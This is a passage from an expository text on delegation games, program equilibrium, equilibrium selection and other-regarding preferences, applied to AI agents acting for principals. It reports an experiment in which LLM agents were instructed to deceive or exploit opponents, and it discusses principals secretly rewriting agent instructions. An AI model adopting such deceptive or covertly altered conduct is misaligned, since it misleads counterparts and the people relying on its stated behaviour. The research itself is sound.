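All this depends on the other side seeing the contract. Suppose each firm announces a target contract, but one secretly promises its agent the ordinary commission. The other agent still cooperates, because it believes the announcement, and the cheating firm earns 5. Since each firm has this option whatever the other does, the firms are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Koçkesen and Ok's *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (2002) reports a general theorem, proved by Katz in 1991, that if nobody can observe the contracts, the game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with delegates as without them.

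Hidden contracts can still matter when one side moves first. In an example from Koçkesen and Ok, one player makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it. If accepted, a low offer gives the proposer 5 and the responder 1, and a high offer gives the proposer 1 and the responder 5. Rejection gives both nothing. A responder acting alone would accept the low offer. But suppose the proposer sees that the responder has paid to hire a delegate, without seeing the contract. The proposer can reason that nobody would pay for a delegate that accepts low offers, conclude that this one would reject them, and make the high offer.

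Such effects do not produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, summarise the result that when contracts are hidden and the parties cannot renegotiate them, the possible outcomes are the Nash equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection, whereas an assurance game keeps both of its equilibria.

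Secret renegotiation has much the same effect as secrecy from the start, because the other agent cannot react to a change it doesn't see. Polo and Tedeschi find an exception when secret payments waste money, and larger payments waste more. Suppose a public contract docks an agent 100 for defecting, and moving money secretly costs 3% of the sum. To make its agent defect, the firm would have to hand back the 100 in secret. That would cost it 3, more than the 2 it would gain from the defection. If a smaller share is lost in the transfer, a larger public penalty can still deter the firm.

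Merzoni shows that owners can still sustain the joint maximum when both firms can revise their contracts, as long as the final versions become public before the managers act. Each side can then respond to the other's deviation. Merzoni suggests that companies could make their contracts public by filing them in public records or requiring shareholders to approve them.

Secret changes are easier with AI delegates because a principal can rewrite their instructions without asking anyone, while a human agent has to agree to a new contract and may want to be paid for it. A published system prompt is therefore good evidence only if others can check, when they deal with the agent, that it is still using that prompt.

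According to *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997), the benefits of delegating unobserved depend partly on the chance of being observed and on whether the parties may meet again. If the other side's agent sees a hidden contract with probability q and otherwise assumes that it is cooperative, the first table of this section applies to the manufacturers again, with its threshold of one half.

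### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz's *program equilibrium*, introduced in 2004, uses no contract and instead makes the delegate's own code visible. Two players simultaneously submit computer programs, each of which takes the other's text as input and outputs a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

A very simple program can sustain cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects if they are not. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the program defects and that player gets at most 1. The text a player submits affects the other program's move, so causal decision theory also recommends submitting the same program. This argument therefore does not depend on evidential decision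 theory, unlike the argument about an agent playing against its copy.

According to Celik and Peters in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, Kalai and colleagues use the same idea to show that two players can reach any joint mixture of actions that gives each at least its *minmax* payoff, the lowest payoff the other player can force on it. But two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

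Conditional commitments can also contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. Similarly, if one player promises to match the other's move and the other promises to mismatch, no outcome satisfies both promises. If both promise to match, they could both cooperate or both defect. Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment, not on the move that results from it.

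*Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* (Wärneryd, 2014) raises a deeper problem with describing a conditional delegate as one that cooperates with its own kind and defects against every other possible delegate. No complete list of possible delegates exists if each can respond in any way to any other. Given any list of rules, one can write a new rule that meets each rule on the list with the opposite of the move that rule makes against itself. The new rule differs from every rule on the list, so the list was incomplete. The problem does not arise for computer programs, because they cannot implement every logically possible rule.

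Wärneryd's solution lets players see only which broad class the other's rule belongs to. In one example, the first class contains the rules that cooperate with members of the first class, and the second contains the rules that defect against them. Each class has two rules, so neither player can identify the other's rule exactly. Mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium, because players need to know only what the other side would do to a cooperator.

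Comparing texts is unreliable because one extra space would make a program treat a cooperative counterpart as an enemy. A program could instead run its counterpart to see what it does, but if both did this, each would run the other without end. Caspar Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε (epsilon), and otherwise runs the other program with itself as the opponent and copies what the other program does. Two such programs always cooperate, after a chain of runs that averages ten programs if ε is 0.1. Their code can differ as long as both follow this rule.

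With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a rival that always defects against this program earns εT + (1 − ε)P, or 1.4 when ε is 0.1. That is less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation as long as ε is below one half. A rival that defects only occasionally is harder to deter. If the real and simulated moves use separate random numbers, it can gain a little when ε is above one third.

### Language models that submit programs

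Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write programs of this kind. They first gave models the code of 239 published strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. This is close to the information Wärneryd's argument requires. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84.2% after they also scrambled every other name in the code. The weakest model that reasoned step by step was right 65.6% of the time on the scrambled code. All the models had more trouble with strategies that randomise.

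These scores aren't direct measures of q, because they count errors about both cooperators and defectors. The strategies also came from a research library, whose contributors had no reason to disguise them. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, but that also helps people who want to write misleading code, not only those trying to understand it.

In the second experiment, copies of one model, Kimi-K2, wrote programs that played against each other and received each other's code. Each pair of agents played ten games of ten rounds, and after each game the agents could study the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The researchers ran each pairing ten times. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped.

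Agents of all three types generally earned most against the cooperative type. The payoff-maximising and deceptive agents exploited it only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and moved towards variants of tit-for-tat. They examined the opponent's code most in the first game and much less afterwards. Cooperation therefore probably resulted more from repetition than from programs reading each other's code, so the experiment is not a clean test of cooperation in a one-off game.

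Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable, as in an assurance game. They also tested the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid. Each player has a colour and loses two points whenever the other takes a coin of that colour. In this game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over from every starting mixture. The researchers suggest that tit-for-tat is easy to code for the prisoner's dilemma, but that an equivalent is harder to code for a game of movement and timing.

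That is a serious limit for real delegates, whose dealings are more like the Coin Game than a choice between two options. Most AI agents' behavior also comes from a large neural network and a set of private instructions, rather than a short program that others can read. A counterpart who saw the network's weights still could not tell what the agent will do.

### What an agent's identity reveals

Agents that meet online can learn who the other is more easily than how it will behave. Under Google's 2025 Agent2Agent protocol, an agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its name, provider and skills, and how others can authenticate themselves to it. A digital signature can show that the card is genuine. But the card describes services, so an honest purchasing agent and an overstating one could publish the same card.

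Knowing the underlying model helps only a little more. Mammadli and colleagues found that some models differ sharply in how they play, but all three types of agent in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment ran on Kimi-K2 and differed only in their instructions. The model's name is therefore weak evidence that an agent will cooperate, since an uncooperative agent can run on the same model. To certify how its agent will behave, a principal would have to show what the agent's instructions are, that they will not change before the deal is done, and that an agent with those instructions cooperates with cooperators.

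Identity is more useful when the parties deal repeatedly, because a victim can remember who cheated. Suppose a self-serving delegate that has cheated can return under a new name, and its partner recognises it with probability ℓ in each later round. The delegate earns T again whenever the partner does not recognise it, so conditional cooperation is an equilibrium only if δ × ℓ exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), where δ is the chance of another round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.8, partners would have to recognise a returning cheat more than 62.5% of the time.

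## Which outcome principals reach when two are stable

When mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, neither principal can bring about the better one alone. The outcome depends on how likely each thinks the other is to cooperate, and on how high that probability must be to make a cooperative delegate worth the risk.

### The tipping share

Let p be the probability that the other principal picks a cooperative delegate. In an assurance game, a cooperative delegate is the better choice if p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S), which rearranges to p > p*, where

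p* = (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S)).

The tipping share is the probability of the other principal cooperating above which cooperation has the higher expected payoff. It equals (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)], where R − T is what a principal loses by defecting on a cooperator and P − S is what it loses by cooperating with a defector. For the partner manufacturers, with T = 2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, both losses are 1 and the tipping share is one half. If a firm lost more by running short while its partner hoarded components, so that S were −2, the tipping share would be three quarters. Mutual cooperation would be worth as much as before, but a firm would need to be more confident of its partner's cooperation to try it.

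The tipping share, p*, also separates the starting beliefs that lead to cooperation from those that lead to defection. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) describes two agents that learn from each other's moves. If each believes the other will cooperate with probability above p*, both cooperate, which makes each more confident in the next round. The set of starting beliefs that lead to an equilibrium is its *basin of attraction*. Cooperation's basin has size 1 − p*, and defection's has size p*.

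The equilibrium with the larger basin is *risk-dominant*. Cooperation is therefore risk-dominant if p* is below one half, meaning that it is the best reply to someone equally likely to cooperate or not. Mutual cooperation is always *payoff-dominant* in an assurance game, because both sides earn more than in the other equilibrium.

### When recognition is good enough, but only just

Conditional delegates that cooperate when unsure show how far apart "stable" and "likely" can be. With base-game payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a probability q of recognising a self-serving delegate, the tipping share is

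p* = (1 − q)/(3q − 1).

Cooperation is an equilibrium when q is above 0.5. At q = 0.55, the tipping share is about 0.69, so a principal has to be about 69% sure of meeting another conditional delegate before choosing one. The tipping share falls to 0.5 at q = 0.6 and to 0.2 at q = 0.75. When q is between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium but the self-serving outcome is risk-dominant.

The gap between the two thresholds can be much wider. Conditional delegates are risk-dominant when

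q > 1 − (R − P)/(T − S),

which includes the sucker's payoff S, unlike the threshold for equilibrium. If S were −5 instead of 0, cooperation would still be an equilibrium above 0.5 but risk-dominant only above 0.8. Blonski and Spagnolo raised the same problem about repeated games. With S back at 0, cooperation there is risk-dominant only if the relationship lasts more than two and a half rounds on average, not just the two that make it an equilibrium.

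### Theories of selection

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten defined payoff dominance and risk dominance in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). They gave priority to payoff dominance because they thought rational players would settle on the equilibrium that both prefer. Harsanyi later favoured risk dominance instead.

Payoff dominance ignores how much a player loses by cooperating when the other side defects. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) compares two games with T = −1, R = 1 and P = 0, where S is −1 in the first and −100 in the second. Mutual cooperation is payoff dominant in both, but the tipping share is 0.33 in the first and 0.98 in the second. A player in the second game could know that the other side wants to cooperate and still reasonably worry that it will defect out of fear that the player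 will defect. *The importance of higher-order beliefs to successful coordination* (Bosworth, 2025) finds that such beliefs about the other side's beliefs affect what people choose in a modified stag hunt.

Risk dominance accounts for this loss and also works for principals with different payoffs. For each equilibrium, Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two sides' losses from deviating alone, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Suppose the motor maker's T is 0 and the casing maker's is 2.5, with R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 for both. The products are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for cooperation and 1 × 1 = 1 for defection. Cooperation is risk-dominant, although the casing maker has to be 67% sure that the motor maker will cooperate before it will do the same.

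But a principal who knows something about the others has no obvious reason to treat their two options as equally likely. Two later theories arrive at risk dominance without assuming equal odds.

The first is evolutionary. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a finite population in which successful strategies spread, but players occasionally switch at random. Take 100 principals with q = 0.75, where the tipping share is 0.2. If all of them have self-serving delegates, about 20 have to switch by chance before a conditional delegate becomes the better choice. If all have conditional delegates, about 80 have to switch before a self-serving one does. As random switches become rarer, the chance of 80 switches shrinks far faster than the chance of 20, so the population spends almost all its time cooperating. At q = 0.55, it takes about 69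 switches to reach cooperation and only 31 to leave it, so self-serving delegates prevail in the long run. Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) reaches a similar result with players who respond to samples of past play.

However, the long-run outcome can take a very long time to arrive. If each of the 100 principals has a 1% chance of switching at random in each period, 20 or more will switch together less than once in ten billion billion periods, so in practice whichever outcome came first would last indefinitely. The counting argument also assumes that random switches are equally common in both states and independent of each other. Principals may experiment more when profits are poor, which would make the bad outcome easier to leave. A single update to a popular model could also change dozens of delegates on the same day, in either direction.

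*Fast Equilibrium Selection* uses players' foresight instead of chance to explain which outcome they reach. The players live in a large population, get few opportunities to switch, and face payoffs that fluctuate slightly. If they are completely patient, they reach the risk-dominant outcome. If they are impatient, the outcome also depends on history, and for some payoffs everyone has to follow once enough players have adopted an action. A firm choosing an agent for the next quarter is probably closer to the impatient case.

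The other theory starts from small differences in what players know. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) studies two players who each observe the payoffs with a slight error. It proves that as the error vanishes, ruling out dominated choices step by step leaves only the risk-dominant choice.

Suppose two firms each test how well conditional delegates recognise self-serving ones, and get slightly different estimates of q. A firm whose estimate is below 0.5 picks a self-serving delegate whatever it expects the other to do. A firm whose estimate is just above 0.5 knows the other's is about as likely to be lower as higher, so it expects cooperation with a probability of at most one half. That is not enough when the tipping share is close to 1, so this firm also picks a self-serving delegate. This rules out cooperation at slightly higher estimates, and the same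 reasoning repeats up to 0.6, where a probability of one half is enough.

The same reasoning could establish cooperation above 0.6 only by working downwards from cases where cooperation is dominant. There are no such cases here, because a conditional delegate never earns more against a self-serving delegate than a second self-serving delegate would. The argument therefore rules out cooperation below 0.6 but does not guarantee it above 0.6. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* proves that a single outcome still survives with many players as the errors vanish, but which outcome survives may depend on the exact form of the errors.

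### Stag hunts in the laboratory

Dal Bó and colleagues tested these ideas on people. In their main experiment, 70 Brown University students each played 16 stag hunts at once, for 15 rounds, never with the same partner twice. Mutual cooperation paid 90 points and mutual defection paid 60 in every game, while T and S varied. The table shows the share of students who chose to cooperate in eight of the games.

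| Tipping share | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 40% | 9% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.67 | 44% | 10% |
| 0.53 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 0.40 | 74% | 80% |
| 0.31 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.24 | 84% | 97% |

If people learn which choice earns more, cooperation should grow in games where it starts above the tipping share and shrink in games where it starts below. This happened in 13 of the 16 games. In the other three, cooperation started above the tipping share but shrank, so the tipping share may understate how confident people need to be that others will cooperate.

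Neither kind of dominance predicted behaviour reliably. By the last round, a majority cooperated in only 7 of the 16 games, although cooperation was payoff-dominant in all of them. Risk dominance was the better predictor on average, but half the students still cooperated in a game with a tipping share of 0.80, and only 40% did in one with a share of 0.47. Results also varied between groups facing identical payoffs. In a game with a tipping share of 0.43, one group of students ended above 90% cooperation and another below 20%.

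Dislike of risk doesn't explain the failures. Behaviour hardly changed when the researchers paid students in lottery chances, a method designed to remove the effect of risk attitudes. The setting mattered more, as students cooperated more when they played only one game per round, and in a game with a tipping share of 0.62 their cooperation grew with experience. Dal Bó and colleagues also pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 participants. In treatments with tipping shares between 0.5 and 0.9, cooperation in the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90%, partly because some designs let the same pairs meet more often.

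In *To Catch a Stag*, Jagau (2024) separated payoff dominance from risk dominance in one-off games without feedback and found that each affects choices independently. Differences in what people believed about others explained most of both effects. A principal instructing an agent may therefore gain more from finding out what other principals expect than from refining its payoff estimates.

People can also coordinate on the riskier outcome when the safe one is risk-dominant. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (Gill, Prowse and Reddinger, 2025), 606 students worked in pairs for three rounds at a time. In each round they could first pay to raise the value of a joint task, and then chose between it and a safe individual task. The safe task paid 73. The joint task paid at least 87 if both chose it, but only 17 to someone who chose it alone. The tipping share was 0.8 before any investment,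 and still 0.51 if both students invested in the first round and drew the best available return. The first round of every match, considered on its own, therefore made the safe task risk-dominant. Most pairs nevertheless coordinated on the joint task. They had two more rounds together, and each student could see whether the other had just invested, which the researchers find can signal an intention to cooperate.

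The evidence closest to conditional delegates comes from repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Dal Bó and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of fifteen articles, which compared always defecting with cooperating until the other side defects. Cooperation rates were low and hardly varied with the size of cooperation's basin of attraction when cooperating was not risk-dominant, but rose with the basin's size once it was. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, add that people who cooperate in a single stag hunt are also more likely to cooperate in repeated games. If principals behave similarly, raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 would achieve little, and improvement would come only with further increases.

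### Larger groups

A cooperative outcome is harder to reach when it requires everyone to cooperate. In a minimum-effort game, each player chooses an effort level, and everyone's benefit rises with the lowest level chosen. The game resembles the service whose quality is the lower of two numbers, but it has no bonus for undercutting, so nobody gains by choosing less effort than the others.

Suppose effort runs from 1 to 7, each unit of the group's minimum effort is worth 2 to everyone, and each unit of a player's own effort costs 1. If all choose 7, each earns 7, and if all choose 1, each earns 1. Someone who chooses 7 when another player chooses 1 earns −5. If the only choices are 1 and 7, choosing 7 instead of 1 gains 6 when all the others choose 7 and loses 6 otherwise, so it raises expected earnings only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. If there are 14 others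 who choose independently, each must choose 7 with a probability above 95%, compared with 50% for a single other player.

van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran the classic experiment with seven effort levels, each of which is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. According to *The Saga of KPR* (2017), groups of 14 to 16 people at first tried for the best equilibrium, but within a few rounds had slid to the safest one. Nobody in such a group is tempted to exploit the others. The fear that one person will choose a low effort is enough.

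Most markets can tolerate some self-serving delegates. *Viable Nash Equilibria* (Kim, Min and Wooders, 2024) reports an experiment that varied how many people could stay out of a joint project before it failed. Each person in a group of 20 chose whether to take part. Those who took part received €8 if enough others did too, and nothing otherwise, while those who stayed out had a 50% chance of €8. If each of the other 19 takes part independently with the same probability, the tipping share is the probability above which taking part is the better choice.

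| Participants needed | Tipping share | Share who took part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 19% | 95% |
| 9 of 20 | 40% | 90% |
| 13 of 20 | 60% | 72% |
| 17 of 20 | 81% | 43% |

In the first three games, enough people took part to make participating the right choice. In the last, those who took part would on average have done better staying out, and with more rounds they would probably have stopped. The payoff from staying out also matters. When it was a 75% chance of €8 and the project needed 13 people, the tipping share rose to about 68% and participation fell to 50%. These figures may somewhat overstate cooperation, because the screen preselected "participate".

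Kim and colleagues also test the *formation index*, a measure proposed by Ehud Kalai. It is the smallest number of players whose commitment to cooperate would make cooperation at least as good as any alternative for each remaining player, whatever the other remaining players did. In the game that needs 13 participants, the index is 12. The index correctly predicts that participation falls as the project needs more people, but it does not account for the effect of the safe alternative.

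Large groups seem to fail to collude because their members are uncertain what the others will do. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) varied the number of players in repeated games and found that a model of this uncertainty predicted when they would collude. Once the experimenters gave players an explicit way to coordinate, the model no longer predicted which equilibrium they reached.

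### How cooperation comes apart

Suppose 100 principals each use a delegate. The delegates meet at random, and conditional ones recognise self-serving ones with probability 0.55. The tipping share is 0.69. Principals review their choice at different times, and each picks the type currently earning more.

| Conditional delegates | A conditional delegate earns | A self-serving delegate earns |
|---|---|---|
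| 80% | 2.51 | 2.44 |
| 65% | 2.14 | 2.17 |
| 40% | 1.53 | 1.72 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.18 |

When 80% of delegates are conditional, they earn slightly more than self-serving ones, which gradually disappear. If a faulty update then makes 15 of the conditional delegates self-serving, the conditional share falls to 65%, and the next principal to review its choice gains 0.03 by switching to a self-serving delegate. Each switch makes the next one a little more profitable, so principals keep switching until no conditional delegates are left and everyone earns 1.

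Self-serving delegates earned less before the update, which is evidence against a prisoner's dilemma, because in one they would have earned more at 80% too. Someone who began watching after the update would see what looks like a prisoner's dilemma, because self-serving delegates then earn more at every step, yet everyone ends up poorer as principals switch to them.

Cooperation can break down even sooner if principals copy rivals they also deal with. In *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018), a stag is worth 1 and a hare is worth a, so the share of cooperators needed to sustain cooperation is normally a. But if each player has k partners and compares itself with one of them, a cooperator that compares itself with a defector has always earned nothing from at least one encounter. The share needed then rises to ka/(k − 1). With a = 0.5, it is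 two thirds instead of one half when players have four partners, and cooperation cannot survive when they have two.

Repairing the original fault doesn't restore cooperation once the share of principals using conditional delegates has fallen. Even if better software raised q from 0.55 to 0.75, a fifth of the principals would have to switch to conditional delegates before anyone else had a reason to follow. A group may also stay stuck partly because its members were less inclined to cooperate from the start, and not only because of its bad history. Al-Ubaydli (2009), in *How large looms the ghost of the past*, separated these explanations by randomising and found that history makes recovery harder, but by less than a simple comparison of groups would suggest.

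## Delegates that give weight to the other side's payoff

A principal that cares only about its own payoff can sometimes gain by choosing a delegate that also gives weight to the other side's. Such a delegate will pass up some of the profit it could have earned for its principal. But if the other delegate sees this and responds by cooperating more, the principal can gain more from that cooperation than it loses in profit.

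Bester and Güth (1998) introduced the standard model in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* to study whether natural selection could favour altruism. People in the model inherit their preferences, act on them, and have more successors if their material payoffs are higher. A preference that everyone shares can last only if no other preference earns more against it. The same condition holds when principals choose their delegates' preferences to maximise their own payoffs, so the same mathematics applies to delegation.

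### How much generosity pays

Suppose the motor maker and the casing maker each have a delegate that decides how much effort to put into their joint machine. If one delegate puts in x and the other y, the first firm's payoff is

x(ky + m − x).

The constant m is positive and measures the return on effort when the partner does nothing. The constant k, between −1 and 1, measures how much the partner's effort adds to that return. In the example below, m = 6 and k = 0.5.

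Each delegate maximises its own principal's payoff plus α (alpha) times the other principal's. A weight of 1 counts both payoffs equally. A self-serving delegate here is one with a weight of zero, which means that it has a self-serving objective and not that it always defects. The delegates see each other's weights and then play a Nash equilibrium. The weight that principals choose follows in four steps:

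1. A delegate with weight α does best to choose x = m/2 + k(1 + α)y/2.
2. The other delegate, with weight β (beta), follows the same rule, so it adds k(1 + β)/2 units of effort for each extra unit it expects from the first.
3. A positive α pushes the first delegate beyond the effort that is best for its principal. At the margin, each extra unit costs the principal αky. But it also draws more effort from the other delegate, and each unit of that is worth kx.
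4. The best weight makes this cost and benefit equal, so αky = kx × k(1 + β)/2. If both principals choose the same weight, then x = y and α = β, which leaves α = k(1 + α)/2, or

α = k/(2 − k).

With k = 0.5, the equilibrium weight is one third. The third step also shows why some generosity benefits the principal even against a self-serving delegate. When α is zero, the direct effect of a small increase in effort barely lowers the principal's payoff, while the other delegate's response raises it appreciably.

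The table shows what the principal on the left earns with three possible weights.

| | Other delegate's weight: 0 | Other delegate's weight: 1/3 | Other delegate's weight: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own delegate's weight: 0** | 16.00 | 16.74 | 18.37 |
| **Own delegate's weight: 1/3** | 16.07 | 16.88 | 18.72 |
| **Own delegate's weight: 1** | 15.43 | 16.20 | 18.00 |

When its partner has a self-serving delegate, a firm can raise its own payoff from 16 to 16.07 by replacing its own self-serving delegate with one that gives the partner's payoff a weight of one third. The partner gains much more, from 16 to 16.74.

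The best joint result is 18 each, which requires both delegates to have a weight of 1. It is not an equilibrium, because either firm could earn 18.72 by lowering its delegate's weight to one third. If both delegates have the equilibrium weight, each firm earns 16.88, so the firms get less than half of the possible gain from 16 to 18. The equilibrium comes closer to the joint optimum as k approaches 1.

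Which game the firms face depends on the delegates they can choose from. If the only weights available are 0 and 1/3, the more generous delegate is strictly dominant, as in a harmony game. If the only weights are 1/3 and 1, or 0 and 1, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, because the less generous delegate is strictly dominant but both firms would be better off if both chose the more generous one. With the full range of weights, the selection game isn't a pure prisoner's dilemma, because a completely self-serving delegate is never the best response to a delegate with a weight of zero or more. It isn't an assurance game either, because it has only one equilibrium, so the firms can't reach a better one by trusting each other.

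### Complements and substitutes

Generosity helps in this example because the firms' efforts are *strategic complements*, meaning that when one side does more, the other benefits from doing more too. If k is negative, efforts are *strategic substitutes*, and when one side does more, the other benefits from doing less, as is typical when people draw on the same limited resource.

Bester and Güth considered only weights from 0 to 1. Alex Possajennikov (2000) allowed negative weights too, as did Bolle (2000) in a comment also called *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* A delegate with a negative weight is spiteful and will give up some of its principal's payoff to reduce the other side's. The formula k/(2 − k) still holds, so when k is −0.5, the equilibrium weight is −0.2.

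*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) illustrates spite with two people fishing in the same lake, with m = 10 and k = −0.5. If both are self-interested, each chooses an effort of 4 and earns 16. If one of them puts a weight of −0.5 on the other's payoff and both know it, that person raises their effort to 4.52, and the other cuts back to 3.87 because fewer fish are left. The spiteful fisher earns 16.02, slightly more than before, and the other earns 14.98.

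If both fishers have the equilibrium weight of −0.2, each earns 15.63, less than each would earn if both were self-interested, so visible preferences leave both sides worse off in this game. Firms that compete on output face the same problem when their owners publicly reward managers for being aggressive. Alger also reports a joint theorem with Jörgen Weibull that extends the pattern to a wide class of games with smooth payoffs and a single equilibrium. Only a positive weight can be stable when strategies are complements, and only a negative one when they are substitutes.

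When each side has just two options, the moves are complements if R − T is greater than S − P, meaning that cooperating compares better with defecting when the other side cooperates. This is true of every assurance game but only some prisoner's dilemmas. In the manufacturers' prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the moves are substitutes, because cooperating lowers a side's payoff by 2 against a cooperator and by only 1 against a defector. A delegate will cooperate with a defector if its weight on the other side's payoff is above 1/4, but with a cooperator only if that weight is above 2/3. Any delegate generous enough for mutual cooperation will therefore also let a self-serving delegate exploit it, so no weight makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium between the principals.

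Suppose instead that T is 4 and S is −2. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the moves are now complements. A delegate with a weight between 0.2 and 1 prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector, which makes it a conditional delegate. Two such delegates can earn 3 each, and a principal that switched to a visibly self-serving delegate would get only 1.

*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) reports that unselfish preferences can bring about stable cooperation in all classes of two-strategy games if players know exactly how altruistic the other side is. The manufacturers' example shows that a fixed weight on the other side's payoff still doesn't help for some payoffs within a class.

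*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) measures how much concern for others is needed for cooperation in a game. It considers agents that each keep a share of their own reward and pass the rest to the others, and defines the game's self-interest level as the largest share they can all keep while still preferring to cooperate. The level is 60% in the manufacturers' prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that keeps 60% of the temptation payoff of 5 gets 3, the same as from mutual cooperation. The measure assumes that both sides share their rewards and does not show that a principal would choose to do so.

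### Visible and hidden preferences

A delegate's generosity affects the other delegate only if the other delegate can see it. In the joint-machine example, suppose the casing maker's delegate expects to meet a self-serving delegate and chooses an effort of 4, but the motor maker has secretly chosen a delegate that gives the casing maker's payoff a weight of one third. The motor maker then earns 15.89, compared with 16 if its delegate were self-serving. If the weights had been visible, the same choice would have earned it 16.07.

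Secrecy can also undermine an existing equilibrium. If both delegates are known to give the other side's payoff a weight of one third, a firm that secretly replaces its delegate with a self-serving one earns 17.02 instead of 16.88. Secret changes to delegation contracts are a problem for the same reason.

Alger reports a general result for large populations whose members meet at random and can't see each other's preferences. Under fairly mild conditions, a population in which each member cares only about their own material payoff can resist any rare preference that would lead to different behaviour. The result can fail in small populations, where even one different individual noticeably changes what the others should do.

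The result also changes if rare types tend to meet their own kind. Let r be the probability that a member of a very rare type meets another member of that type. The stable preference then gives a weight of 1 − r to one's actual payoff and r to the payoff one would get if the other side acted the same way. Alger and Weibull call people with such preferences *Homo moralis*, because the second part resembles Kant's test of what would happen if everyone acted as you do. In one stag hunt, a hare is worth 1, a shared stag is worth 2 to each hunter, and someone who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. If r is above one half, the only equilibrium among such people is for everyone to hunt the stag. This could apply to delegates that seek out others of their own type, but not to delegates that meet at random, however common their type is.

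*Interactive Alignment* (2026) points out that designers can choose whether others can observe an AI's preferences, whereas biology constrains this in animals. Bester and Güth's model could therefore fit AI delegates better than the living creatures it describes, provided that the preferences the delegates display are hard to fake. The principals' preferences may also change. Ao and Wu find that moral AI creates selection pressure against the preferences that make it valuable.

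### When complex preferences carry a cost

A delegate that responds to the other side's preferences has to work out what the other delegate wants and what it will do. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton ask whether preferences about others' payoffs survive if this reasoning takes up resources. They keep Bester and Güth's payoffs and visible preferences, but add simpler agents that always take the same action.

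Even without costs, these simpler agents make generosity less secure. In the joint-machine example, two delegates that each give the other side's payoff a weight of one third both choose an effort of 4.5. A delegate that always chooses 4.5 earns just as much among them, so selection doesn't remove it. A population that always chooses 4, the effort each of two self-serving delegates would choose, is also hard to displace, because its members don't respond to generosity and a generous delegate gains nothing from them.

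If reasoning has any cost, delegates that always choose 4.5 earn more than the generous delegates they imitate. Once delegates that always choose 4.5 are common, the best reply to them is an effort of about 4.1, and the best reply to that is lower still. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that when there is only one game and reasoning has any positive cost, the only stable strategy is to always take the base game's equilibrium action. In this game that action is an effort of 4, so the firms end up with the same outcome as if both had used self-serving delegates.

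Generosity can return when delegates play several different games. An agent that relies on fixed actions needs a separate action for each game, while an agent that reasons can use one weight on the other side's payoff for all of them. If the penalty for each additional number an agent stores is large enough, the reasoning agent does better overall.

The researchers simulated populations of ten agents that played two versions of the game, one with k = 0.5 and the other with k = −0.5. With no penalty for storing numbers, most populations ended up close to the lowest total payoff, with everyone playing the base-game equilibrium. With a penalty of 0.0015 per stored number, every population came to consist of reasoning agents that gave positive or negative weight to the other side's payoff. That penalty is only about 0.3% of what a self-serving player would earn against another self-serving player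 in the game with k = 0.5, but it is 150 times the penalty the researchers assumed for reasoning itself, a ratio they acknowledge might seem unrealistic.

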